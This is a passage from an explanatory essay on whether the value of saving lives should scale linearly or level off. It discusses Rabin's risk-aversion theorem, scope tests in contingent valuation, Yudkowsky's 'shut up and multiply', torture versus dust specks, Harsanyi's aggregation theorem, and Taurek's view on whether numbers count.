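The reasoning is simplest for the $10 bet. If she refuses it, the next $11 are worth no more to her than her last $10, so they are worth at most 10/11 as much per dollar. Suppose she would refuse the bet again if she were $11 richer. Then the following $11 would be worth at most 10/11 as much per dollar as the $10 just below them. Because her curve is concave, those $10 are worth no more per dollar than the $11 block they belong to. So if she keeps refusing as she gets richer, each $11 block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block before it. After twenty blocks, when she is $220 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much as a dollar she would lose now. After eighty blocks, when she is $880 richer, it is worth at most 1/2,000 as much.

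Measured at the value of her last ten dollars, the first block is worth at most $10, the second at most $9.09, the third at most $8.26, and so on. Even an endless series of blocks adds up to at most $110, so no gain, however large, could be worth more to her than that. The dollars she loses become more valuable as she gets poorer, so a loss of $100 is enough to outweigh any gain.

Her utility must therefore be bounded, with a ceiling so low that she hardly cares about becoming rich. The curve 1 − exp(−n/K) is an example, because its risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. With K = $1,100, a person narrowly refuses a coin toss that would either lose her $100 or win her $110. She also refuses any coin toss that could lose her $763 or more, whatever the prize.

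The same arithmetic applies to lives. Suppose an official refuses an even chance of losing 100 lives or saving 110, and would do so at any population size, because she thinks each additional life matters less than the one before. She must then also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 lives or saving any number, however large.

Rabin shows that an implausible result follows even if a person doesn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and above that level her utility curve is straight, so each extra dollar adds the same utility. With $340,000, she would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

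Some economists reply that the theorem counts only against utility that depends on total wealth. If utility depends on the gains and losses in a single bet, and starts again from zero with the next one, a person can refuse small bets without these consequences. Others answer that this abandons standard expected utility theory for something close to prospect theory. Similarly, the curve fitted to the bird payments works only if the donor starts counting again with each appeal. Giving up expected utility may not avoid the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many rival theories.

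Rabin thinks people refuse small bets mainly because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and because they consider each bet by itself. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. The 100 tosses have an average gain of $5,000 and about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money overall. If the diminishing value of money explained why someone refused the single toss over a wide range of wealth, that person would refuse all 100 as well.

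### Is caution about small risks a mistake?

Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, conclude that worrying about modest risks usually works against people's own goals. A person faces thousands of modest risks in her life, and if they are independent, the good and bad results mostly cancel out. She gives up a lot of money and avoids little risk if she refuses favourable bets one at a time.

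In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, treating choices separately left people worse off for certain. Participants chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 84% took the sure gain, and 87% took the gamble on the loss. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% of people made both. When people in a later study saw the two combinations directly, nobody chose the worse one.

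People also misjudge the risk in a series of bets. In another experiment, students could play 150 favourable gambles with a 1-in-300 chance of losing money overall. On average they thought the chance was 1 in 4, and 49% agreed to play. After they saw a chart of the true odds, 90% agreed.

Rabin and Bazerman accept that people can sensibly avoid a life-changing loss, or risks that will all go wrong together. They also accept that a traveller who would worry throughout her holiday may be right to buy the rental company's insurance. These exceptions limit what their argument implies about rescuing people. A foundation that funds hundreds of unrelated projects can expect its failures and successes to balance out, but a government preparing for one pandemic can't, so its caution might reflect a considered view about lives.

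### The dispute over scope tests

Environmental economists have argued about flat payments since the 1980s. In a method called contingent valuation, they ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the state of Alaska funded such a survey, which found that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), one of the economists who ran it, reports that Exxon settled for about that amount. Exxon also sponsored much of the research that criticized the method, so interested parties funded research on both sides.

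The usual check on such a survey is a scope test, which checks whether people offer to pay more for more of the good. In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) wanted a stricter adding-up test. The amount people would pay to save 2,000 birds, plus the amount they would pay to save another 198,000 once the first 2,000 are safe, should equal the amount they would pay to save 200,000. They knew of no survey that had passed, and concluded that the method was unfit for assessing damages or for weighing costs and benefits. An OECD review of the debate quotes Hausman as calling the method "hopeless" in 2012 and saying that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

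An adding-up test is also a good test of the charitable reading. The person with K = 834 would pass it, since she would pay $80 for the first 2,000 birds and $8 for the rest. If people paid nearly $80 for each group, a ceiling on the value of the total number saved could not explain their answers. Carson replies that Diamond's version of the test needs strong extra assumptions. For the bird survey, it assumes that people are indifferent between keeping birds from dying in oil and adding the same number of birds to the population, but someone who objects to oil companies killing birds would not be indifferent. Economists were still debating adding-up tests in 2020, according to the blog post *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025).

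Carson blames most flat results on poor surveys. Respondents may doubt that a large programme will happen, or may not believe that the two programmes differ. If one group hears that buying a habitat will protect two species and another hears that it will protect five, people in the first group may reasonably assume that all five will benefit.

Carson also found that some of the critics' data showed more sensitivity to scope than it seemed to. In one of the Exxon-sponsored surveys, people would pay an average of $28.54 to protect a single large wilderness area and $78.90, nearly three times as much, to protect all 57. The better-known wilderness survey found a difference of only 28%. Carson still counts the original bird study as evidence of insensitivity to scope.

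Reviews of the evidence disagree about how often surveys fail scope tests. Carson's 1997 review covered 22 studies, of which four failed and two had mixed results. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) counted 111 studies of goods that people value at least partly without using them, and 54% failed (*Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*).

Even a survey that passes a scope test may show only a weak response. Burrows and colleagues calculated scope elasticities, the percentage by which payments rise when the quantity rises by 1%, for the 21 studies that allowed it. An elasticity of 1 would mean that payments rise in proportion to quantity. Twelve studies were below 0.2, so people would pay at most about 2.5 times as much for 100 times the quantity, and only three were above 0.5. The elasticity in the bird study is about 0.02.

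A more recent analysis suggests caution about counting passes and failures. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, repeated 52 tests of whether payments differed in the expected direction, nine of them scope tests. Between 26% and 73% of the results were significant at the 90% level, depending on the statistical method. A survey can therefore pass or fail because of how the researchers estimate the payments, though Whitehead and colleagues say this is not a verdict on contingent valuation.

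Other economists think that weak responses can reflect ordinary preferences. Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, studied utility functions that are "directionally bounded". Roughly, this means that more of the environmental good, with everything else held fixed, can raise a person's utility only up to some limit. They proved that such functions satisfy the standard assumptions about consumers and can still make the amount a person will pay respond arbitrarily little to quantity. The fitted bird curve is a simple case. If a person's utility is her money in dollars plus 88 × (1 − exp(−n/834)), she will pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 without any inconsistency. Amiran and Hagen conclude that failing a scope test is not enough to reject a survey, though they add that a weak response isn't always acceptable. Their proof shows that people could have such preferences, but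 testing whether they do requires looking at their other choices, including those between gambles.

Interviews give some idea of what people have in mind. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) asked 617 property owners in northern Wisconsin what they would pay for smaller and larger amounts of several goods. They reported the study in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, an early version of a paper published in 2005.

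| Good | Smaller amount | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water quality | $107 for one chain of lakes | $260 for all lakes in two counties |
| Wolves | $42 for 300 | $40 for 800 |
| Biodiversity | $173 for two counties | $125 for all of northern Wisconsin |

One man would pay $500 for 300 wolves but only $100 for 800, because he thought 800 would cause trouble with people and turn the public against them. His reason is sensible, but it makes his value for wolves rise and then fall rather than level off at a ceiling. A property owner offered $500 for the local chain of lakes and $100 for all the lakes, including that chain, because she felt more responsible for the water near home. Her answers make sense as a statement about her own duty, but as a measure of what clean lakes are worth to her, they would mean that the extra lakes made the deal worse.

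People's offers for the lakes passed the scope test, but the average offer rose 2.4-fold for hundreds of times as many lakes, from four in the local chain to more than 2,300 in the two counties. Only 41% of people offered more for all the lakes than for the chain.

Economists also disagree about warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving. Burrows and colleagues think it makes up much of what these surveys measure. Bishop (2018) argues in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* that it would flatten payments only in extreme circumstances, and that valuations should include it as a real benefit.

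### What would the right payment have been?

In another online discussion of the bird study, a commenter objected that nobody who calls the answers biased has said what a correct answer would be. Each respondent saw only one question, and how much to pay for 2,000 birds is a matter of preference. If $80 is acceptable, paying the same amount per bird would mean $8,000 for 200,000 birds and $8 million for 200 million, which almost nobody could pay. If people instead started from what they would pay to save every bird on Earth and scaled down in proportion, they would offer almost nothing for 200,000.

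The objection is right that no single payment is irrational. Someone who values birds linearly might offer $80 for 2,000 birds, or 88 cents for 2,000 and $88 for 200,000. It is also right that payments can't keep rising in proportion to the number of birds, since people run out of money even if their values have no ceiling. But the survey assigned people to the three groups at random, so the averages are a fair guide to what the same people would have offered for a different number of birds. The answers as a group can therefore still be wrong.

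Answers to factual questions can be just as flat. A participant in a similar discussion described a study in which some people estimated the chance that the Syrian government would fall within three months and others estimated it for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%, while the most accurate forecasters gave 15% and 24%. No single answer was obviously wrong, but doubling the time should usually have raised the estimate by more than one percentage point. The ordinary forecasters had apparently paid little attention to the length of time, and no difference in values could justify that.

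Survey respondents may overlook the number of birds in the same way. But the laws of probability and the facts about Syria limit what a forecaster can reasonably say, and nothing similar determines how much more 200,000 birds should matter than 2,000. The commenter's objection therefore works against anyone who says payments should have risen a hundredfold, but it does not help a respondent who believes every bird matters equally and meant their payment to reflect that.

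## What are the arguments for multiplying by the numbers?

Many people believe that every bird, or at least every person, matters equally. In essays from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that they should then act on the numbers, even when the result feels wrong. His slogan was "shut up and multiply". *Shut Up and Multiply*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum he founded, defines this as the skill of accepting an expected-utility calculation when a person can tell that her intuition is wrong and the calculation is right. If she can't tell, the page says, she should do the calculation and then follow her intuition.

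In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky lists several things that people might mean by utilitarianism and accepts these four:

- A 50% chance of something bad should weigh half as much as the certainty of it.
- Two harmful events are worse than one.
- Two independent harms to different people are exactly twice as bad as one.
- However much worse one harm is than another, it is better to risk some tiny chance of the worse harm than to suffer the lesser one for certain.

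Someone with a bounded curve can accept everything on this list except the claim that two harms are exactly twice as bad as one. In terms of choices, that claim means that a 10% chance of both harms is as bad as a 20% chance of one. An argument for multiplying must support this claim to show that she is wrong.

### A brain that does not multiply

In one experiment, people gave more to treat one sick child than to treat eight. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because the brain can't multiply by eight. If the reason were instead that each child's good fortune makes the others' less valuable, it would be hard to explain why adding one happy child to 1,329,342,409 should make things better while adding seven more made them worse. He expects that people who see this will stop treating equal payments to save 5,000 and 50,000 lives as a moral discovery.

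In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2008) draws a distinction that helps in judging this argument. Some evidence against a moral intuition supports the opposite view, but other evidence only gives a reason to stop relying on the intuition. If a woman learns that she disapproves of a practice only because of her upbringing, she loses a reason to think it wrong, but she has not learned that it is permissible.

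Similarly, if the brain ignores quantity, payments that stay flat as the numbers grow are poor evidence that value is flat, but they are not evidence that it is linear either. The experiments are just as compatible with a value curve that bends only after several billion lives.

### Lives elsewhere

Yudkowsky argues that the value of saving lives is linear because saving a life here shouldn't matter less when other people are alive far away. In his view, saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one, however many billions of people live elsewhere in the universe.

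This is a problem for anyone who applies a bounded curve to the total population. Suppose her K is 10 billion, and astronomers discover another planet with 100 billion people. The value she places on one more life falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If she would have given $5,000 to save a stranger on Earth, and her money matters as much to her as before, she would now give about 23 cents.

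However, the discovery wouldn't change which of two rescue plans she preferred. On the curve 1 − exp(−n/K), adding the same number of people to every outcome shrinks all the differences in value between outcomes by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Yudkowsky's argument works against her only when she compares lives with something else, such as money. If the amount she would give for a life must never depend on how many other people exist, each life must add the same value, which makes her curve a straight line.

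But this premise is very close to the conclusion. The dispute is about whether the value of lives adds up in the same way as their number. A person who cares about the survival of humanity as well as about individuals might think that the last thousand people on Earth matter more than a thousand out of 8 billion. She would reject the premise, and the fact that lives can be counted gives her no reason to accept it.

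A donor could also avoid the problem of the distant planet by counting only the people she saves herself. Yudkowsky's *One Life Against the World* (2007) has an example that applies to her. Two deaf children are asleep on a railway line as a train approaches. A man drags one clear, then stops to drink a Diet Pepsi, reasoning that a single life is already unimaginably valuable and he has done his good deed. Almost anyone would think he should save the second child.

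The example is convincing against someone who thinks one rescue is enough, but it doesn't show that the second child matters exactly as much as the first. On the bounded curve with K = 1,000, the second rescue is worth 99.9% as much as the first, so the bounded valuer would go back for the other child too. Yudkowsky's other example in the essay is a philanthropist who could spend $10 million on a cure for a disease that affects 100 people or on an equally likely cure for one that will kill 10,000. If she valued lives on the same bounded curve, she would choose the second cure, which she would value at almost 1, against 0.095 for the first.

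### Adding up rescues

Suppose a donor can give $20 to each of five efforts that save 5,000 people apiece, or $100 to one effort that saves 50,000. If she thinks saving 5,000 people is worth as much as saving 50,000, the five small efforts will seem better, although together they save only half as many people. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who would rather save 50,000 people than 25,000 already has a reason to choose the large effort. The same is true if several people make the donations.

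This is a good argument against a donor who starts counting from zero with each appeal. With K = 1,000, she thinks the five small rescues together are almost five times as good as the large one. But the argument assumes only that saving more people is better, and a donor who applies a bounded curve to the total also prefers the large rescue. With K = 10 billion, she thinks it is almost exactly twice as good as the five small ones together.

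In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky considers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. He says most people choose the 400, and calls this foolish because the gamble saves 450 on average. His calculation assumes that lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility, meaning that each one is worth as much as the one before. He states this assumption in parentheses but doesn't argue for it there, and a person with a concave or bounded curve denies it.

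The premise often makes no difference to this choice, though. The bounded valuer with K = 1,000 also takes the gamble, because she values it at 0.354 and the certain rescue of the 400 at 0.330. She would choose the certain rescue only if K were below about 331. The logarithmic valuer, however, chooses the certain rescue.

As in the Asian disease problem, most people switch to the gamble when Yudkowsky describes the same options in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, but this doesn't show which of their two answers they should give up.

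He also thinks a good choice should be one a person would be happy to make repeatedly. Over 100 independent emergencies of this kind, always gambling would save an average of 45,000 people instead of 40,000, with about a 1-in-1,200 chance of saving fewer than 40,000. Someone with K = 300 would still refuse all 100 gambles, much as in Samuelson's coin-toss example. This is a strong reason to reject such a low ceiling, but not a ceiling with K = 10 billion, since a person with that curve would take the gamble every time.

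### Choosers who go in circles

A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what she started with. Yudkowsky thinks that people who make the usual Allais choices can be exploited in a similar way.

Suppose the director of a rescue service prefers saving 900 people for certain to an even chance of saving 2,000, but prefers a 5% chance of saving 2,000 to a 10% chance of saving 900. Her team has a 10% chance of reaching the scene. If it arrives, its current plan will certainly save 900 people, while a riskier plan would have an even chance of saving 2,000. Before the team leaves, she prefers the riskier plan and pays a dollar to switch to it. If the team arrives, she prefers the original plan and pays another dollar to switch back. She has then spent two dollars to end up with the plan she started with. She could save the second dollar by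 sticking to the riskier plan, but she would then be acting against her preference at that moment.

The essay *On expected utility, part 2* uses consistency to defend taking long shots. In its example, someone can either save one life for certain or toss a coin that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails. If she prefers the coin toss, the independence axiom implies that she should still prefer it when the whole choice will matter only if several other coins land heads. A low probability is therefore not enough reason for her to change her mind.

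Now suppose she would always give up a certain rescue for an even chance of saving five times as many people. After ten steps, she must prefer a 1-in-1,024 chance of saving about 9.8 million people to saving one for certain. But consistency doesn't require her to accept every step. The bounded valuer with K = 1,000 would give up 625 certain lives for an even chance of saving 3,125, but she would not give up 3,125 certain lives for an even chance of saving 15,625. No series of offers can lead her back to an option she gave up, because she ranks any two options the same way no matter how many coins must land heads before she gets either one.

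Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment on the essay *Boredom vs scope insensitivity* that a person can value lives less than linearly and still calculate instead of relying on intuition alone. She multiplies utilities by probabilities, but the utility of saving 2,000 people need not be twice that of saving 1,000. Another commenter replied that "multiply" suggests linear value, so people who don't mean that should use a different word. The arguments from consistency support multiplying utilities by probabilities, but they don't show that value is linear in the number of lives saved.

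### Torture or dust specks

In 2007, Yudkowsky asked his readers whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people each to get a dust speck in the eye. The speck would irritate them for a moment and have no other consequences. A tower of exponents with three 3s, 3^(3^3), equals 7,625,597,484,987. Yudkowsky's number, written 3^^^3, is a tower with that many 3s. Many readers chose the specks as the lesser evil, but Yudkowsky chose the torture.

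*Feeling Moral* has a similar example with hiccups and a fatal shark attack. Yudkowsky claims there that if hiccups are bad at all, some number of them must be worse than the attack, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence". This claim is too strong. Suppose the badness of n hiccups is 1 − exp(−n/K), where K is a positive constant, and the badness of the attack is 10. Each additional hiccup makes things worse, but the total stays below 1, so no number of hiccups is as bad as the attack. A person who maximizes expected utility with these numbers satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

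He gave a better argument in 2008, which philosophers call a spectrum argument. One person suffering 50 years of torture is surely less bad than a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros) suffering it for one second less. That in turn is less bad than a far larger number suffering for slightly less time again. After enough small steps, the harm is no worse than a dust speck. The argument has three premises:

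- For any number of people suffering a harm, some larger number suffering a slightly milder harm would be worse.
- A finite number of these steps leads from torture to a dust speck.
- "Worse than" is transitive, so if each step is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first.

The number of people needn't grow very fast. If each step shortens the torture by 1% and multiplies the number of people by 1,000, it takes about 2,100 steps to get from 50 years to one second. Further steps can reduce the intensity of the pain. Even 10,000 steps would require 10^30,000 people, which is tiny compared with 3^^^3.

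A person with a ceiling rejects the first premise. Suppose she multiplies the severity of a harm by 1 − exp(−n/K), where n is the number of people affected and K is 10 billion. She agrees that each of the first four steps makes things worse, which brings her to a trillion people suffering 48 years of torture. She has to reject the fifth step, because a trillion people is already so close to the ceiling that no number of people suffering for about six months less would seem worse to her.

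This is very hard to believe, and it is the real drawback of a ceiling in this case, but it is consistent. She will also choose the specks if the torture is more than 10 billion times as bad as one speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so this holds if a second of torture is more than about six times as bad as a speck that lasts a second.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels instead use similar sequences to argue that "better than" isn't transitive, although Huemer thinks transitivity is among the moral principles that people have most reason to trust. Another response is to put torture in a higher category, so that no amount of mild discomfort can outweigh it. Yudkowsky replies that the lower category would then never affect a decision, because some tiny chance of preventing a worse harm would always determine the choice. People who say that no amount of money is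 worth a life still drive an extra mile to save $10, which slightly raises the risk of a death. His reply works against strict priority but not against a ceiling, since harms below a ceiling still count in every decision.

The experiments on scope insensitivity are less relevant here than they may seem because, as the Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, they compare different numbers of people with the same problem. A person can be sure that eight sick children need more help than one without having any view on whether enough mild pains could be as bad as one agony.

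Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends Yudkowsky's choice in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. In the discussion of that essay, a reader objected that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events, and that nobody suffers the total. But nobody suffers the total when two people are tortured either, and torturing two people is still worse than torturing one. Anyone who makes this objection needs to explain why separate harms add up when they are severe but not when they are mild.

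### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest formal argument for adding comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and an observer who judges what would be best for the group. In outline, he assumed:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If some people prefer one of them and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too.

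Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight positive. To make the weights equal, one must also assume that the observer is impartial and can measure different people's utilities on a common scale.

The rescue gamble shows why this conflicts with a bounded curve. Suppose 2,000 people are in danger, and each cares only about her own chance of survival. The service can save 900 of them for certain, chosen by lot, or take an even chance of saving all 2,000. The safe plan gives each person a 45% chance of survival and the gamble gives her 50%, so all 2,000 prefer the gamble. An observer with either the bounded curve (K = 1,000) or the logarithmic curve still chooses the safe plan.

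A small change to the example shows that the curve has to be a straight line. If the service saves m people chosen by lot, each person's chance of being saved is m/2,000. If it instead takes a gamble with an m/2,000 chance of saving everyone, each person's chance is the same. Everyone is indifferent between the two options, so the observer must be too. The utility of saving m people is therefore m/2,000 times the utility of saving all 2,000, which makes saving 1,000 people half as good as saving 2,000.

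This is a better argument than the appeal to 1 + 1 + 1 because it doesn't assume that value adds up. It starts from the idea that the observer should not be more cautious on people's behalf than they would be for themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an accessible guide to the theorem in 2022, presents it as support for an ethics centred on other people's interests rather than the chooser's moral feelings.

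Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose two patients need a medicine, there is only one dose, and it would be equally good for either of them to get it. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand the dose to one patient, because the coin gives both a fair chance. But the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either outcome. An observer who cares about fairness in this way breaks the axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

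The people in danger may also care about more than their own survival. If all 2,000 live in one village, each might accept a lower chance of surviving to make sure somebody is left to raise the children. They might then prefer the safe plan, and the observer could choose it without overruling anyone. The theorem allows a curve that flattens because the people affected want some of the group to survive, but it rules out one that flattens only because the observer is cautious.

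Even if all its assumptions are correct, the theorem applies only when the same people exist whatever the observer chooses. A rescue meets this condition, because the people in danger already exist and the choice affects only how long they live. The theorem does not show how much better it would be for more people to exist in the first place.

If value is the total of everyone's welfare, a world of 20 billion people is twice as good as a world of 10 billion who are equally well off. If value is average welfare, the two worlds are equally good. If it is the average multiplied by 1 − exp(−N/K), where N is the population and K is 10 billion, the larger world is about 1.37 times as good as the smaller one, and no world with that level of welfare can be more than about 1.58 times as good as the smaller one. For any fixed population, all three rules amount to adding up individual utilities, so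 they are all consistent with Harsanyi. His third assumption can't be used to choose between them, because the extra 10 billion people have no preferences in the world where they never exist.

Economists and philosophers have extended the theorem to populations of different sizes by adding premises. A common one is that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect. This is essentially Yudkowsky's claim about lives elsewhere. Someone who thinks the value of another life depends on how many people there are can therefore accept Harsanyi's original theorem but reject the extension.

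### Intuitions about very large numbers

Many people trust their intuition that no number of dust specks could be as bad as torture more than they trust any premise in these arguments. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome argues against relying on such intuitions, because nobody can intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. He compares the problem to building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled a lot of wood, but people who wanted to span wide rivers with steel needed a theory.

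Huemer gives more general reasons to trust some intuitions over others. He thinks emotion, culture and evolution are more likely to distort judgements about particular cases than judgements about abstract principles. Evolution, for example, had little opportunity to shape people's views on whether value is additive. He gives special weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which include transitivity and the principle that adding something good makes a situation better if nothing is lost. Another is that if A will exist either way, it doesn't affect whether choosing B over C is right. This supports Yudkowsky's view that distant lives shouldn't affect a local choice.

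Huemer's *In defence of repugnance*, also from 2008, applies this approach to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of very happy people. Most people reject this claim. Huemer argues that several factors may distort their intuition, and that theories designed to avoid the conclusion have even less plausible results.

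But Huemer also says that abstract principles can go wrong because people tend to judge them by the cases that come easily to mind. In his example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems obvious until one considers two assassins who fire at the same man. The first bullet kills him, but without it the second would have killed him a moment later. The principle that value adds up may likewise seem obvious because people test it on two children on a railway line and not on 3^^^3 people. Huemer thinks formal intuitions mostly escape this problem, since people can see why they must be true, but his list of them does not include the claim that two lives are always worth exactly twice as much as one.

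Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, defends the intuition that no number of mild hangnail pains, each suffered by a different person, would be worse than two years of torture for one person. Sceptics of this intuition think that comparing the two requires an intuitive grasp of billions of years of hangnail pain. Pummer argues that the intuition has decent support that doesn't depend on grasping or imagining such numbers. A judgement about every number doesn't always require picturing a large one. For example, we can see that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1, however many terms there are, without imagining a googol of them.

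Mogensen (2022) also finds the case against these intuitions unconvincing. The paper reviews Broome's and Huemer's arguments and the psychological evidence, including findings that people respond less strongly to groups of victims than to single victims.

Broome's comparison with bridges is also limited, because engineers can load a bridge to see whether it holds, but nobody can check a theory of value against 3^^^3 people. The theory rests on judgements about smaller cases, and extending a straight line from them is as much a guess as extending a curve. Harsanyi's argument about the rescue doesn't need such a guess, since it involves only 2,000 people. A person can test it by asking which plan she would want if she were one of them.

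## What are the arguments for keeping bounded responses as values?

People enjoy a film less each time they watch it, and nobody calls this a mistake. In his 2009 essay *Boredom vs Scope Insensitivity*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why, then, it should be a mistake to care less than a hundred times as much about a hundred strangers as about one. He noted that Yudkowsky had defended boredom as a gift of evolution but treated scope insensitivity as an obvious error.

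Dai separates feelings from decisions. Saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, just as watching a film twice doesn't give twice the pleasure. People's choices also level off as the numbers grow, but feelings could level off without choices doing so, or the reverse. For example, the student Daniel multiplied his $3 by the number of oiled birds even though his feelings had not grown.

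Dai thinks people should decide whether to rewatch a film by how it feels, because they value watching it only for the enjoyment it gives them. Some people say they value strangers' lives apart from how it feels to save them, and others say they don't. Dai proposes that any argument meant to persuade the others to value lives linearly, and apart from feelings, must not work equally well as an argument against boredom. For example, the argument that strangers' lives must be valuable because saving them feels good fails this test, because watching a good film also feels good, and that doesn't make the hundredth viewing worth anything.

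Other arguments pass the test easily. Harsanyi's, for example, starts from what a rescue does for the person rescued, so it gives no reason to object to boredom with a film. The hundredth viewing repeats an experience for the same viewer, while the hundredth rescue saves someone who has never been rescued before. One reader of the essay pointed out that the true parallel would be paying to save the same person a hundred times.

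Dai also doubted that scope insensitivity is an arithmetic error, since it appears with as few as two people and the brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other settings. He thought it was more likely an adaptation, like boredom. But people can reject the results of an adaptation. And even if boredom shows that a response may reasonably level off, it gives no reason to give eight sick children less help than one.

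Dai ended by betting that people who reached reflective equilibrium would become more empathetic, but not fully linear. People sometimes regret their boredom, as when a music lover's favourite piece no longer moves him, and some wish they had more empathy. If they could edit their feelings, they might remove some of these limits. But someone who removed all her boredom might do one thing over and over, and someone who removed all her scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else she values for strangers who care little about her.

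He offered no evidence for this bet, and it doesn't imply a ceiling, since logarithmic concern is also less than linear but has no ceiling. Someone could avoid the sacrifice that worried him by valuing strangers' lives linearly and giving her own life and friends a large weight.

### Dividing instead of multiplying

In *Shut Up and Divide?* (2010), Dai described running Yudkowsky's calculation backwards. While other LessWrong users debated whether an Italian court had wrongly convicted the American student Amanda Knox of murder, he wondered why he wasn't interested. He realised that, having noticed how limited his concern for humanity was, he had concluded that it made no sense to care much about any one person he happened to hear of.

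Daniel could have done the same with the birds. Suppose he had started with the most he was willing to give for all 10,000 birds in the spill, say $50. Each bird would then be worth half a cent to him, and he would have no reason to spend three minutes washing one.

Dai argues that a person can't use consistency to decide whether to trust her strong response to one victim or her weak response to a million. Multiplying the first and dividing the second both make value linear in the number of lives, and differ only in how much each life is worth, so his essay isn't an argument for a ceiling. He also asked whether people should keep both responses, and with them their scope insensitivity.

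Dai (2022), in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, returned to the essay as a challenge to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He said he was pointing out an apparent symmetry that should leave people uncertain, not recommending division. In the discussion, one reader answered that he wants to want to help strangers and has no matching wish to care less. This kind of evidence bears on considered preferences. But the reader also admitted that when he argues for effective altruism, he appeals to people's occasional desire to help and ignores their more common lack of interest.

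The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued for trusting the response to individuals because, as people get to know someone, they find reasons to care about her that were there before they met. If so, their weak concern for strangers partly reflects ignorance, and reflection should strengthen it. Dai replied that relationships explain much more of whom people care about than knowledge does. A father cares more about his own child than about a stranger's, even if he has never seen either. Dai is probably right about the psychology, but Chappell's claim is about which reasons people would recognize on reflection. A father can love his own child more and still accept that other children matter just as much.

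### Taurek on numbers

Some philosophers defend insensitivity to numbers without appealing to feelings. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that someone who can rescue either five strangers or a sixth has no duty to rescue the five. He wrote that he might toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and that he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. He reasoned that each death is a loss to the person who dies, and that no single person suffers all five losses.

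Taurek thought that people who count lives treat them as valuable objects. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university teaching notes, illustrates this with a museum fire. A rescuer who wants to preserve valuable things should save a room with five fine paintings rather than a room with one. But a rescuer who cares about people, and who must choose between saving five and saving one, takes up each person's point of view, and for the one, his own death is worse than the deaths of the five.

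Taurek also argued that if David, the sixth person, owned a drug that could save either him or the five, he could permissibly take it, so a third party should be free to give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may save himself, but a third party loses nothing by saving the five, so David's permission doesn't extend to her. Parfit also denied that counting shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

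Taurek's view differs from a bounded curve that reaches its ceiling at one life, though the two can look alike. Someone with that curve would see no gain in saving all six people instead of one, but Taurek would save all six if he could, because each has a claim on his help. He puts no ceiling on the total value of lives because he doesn't believe losses to different people add up to a total.

Yishai Cohen argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that Taurek's view leads to inconsistency across a series of choices. In a simple case, a boat is on its way to save Ann and Ben. Taurek would allow the captain to turn towards Carl instead. If she could then no longer reach Ben, he would allow her to turn from Carl towards Ann alone. These two permissible turns would leave Ben dead without benefiting anyone.

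In *Save the Five*, Zach Barnett argues for saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose someone rolled a die yesterday to divide six people, numbered 1 to 6, between two islands. The person whose number came up is on the small island, and the other five are on the large one. A rescuer who doesn't know the result must choose which island to send a ship to. Barnett starts with one person, Alex. If one button saves Alex only if his number came up and another saves him only if it did not, the rescuer should press the second, which gives him a 5/6 chance instead of 1/6. Now suppose she has such a pair of buttons for each of the six. Pressing the better one each time improves that person's chance without affecting anyone else's, and the six choices together amount to sending the ship to the large island.

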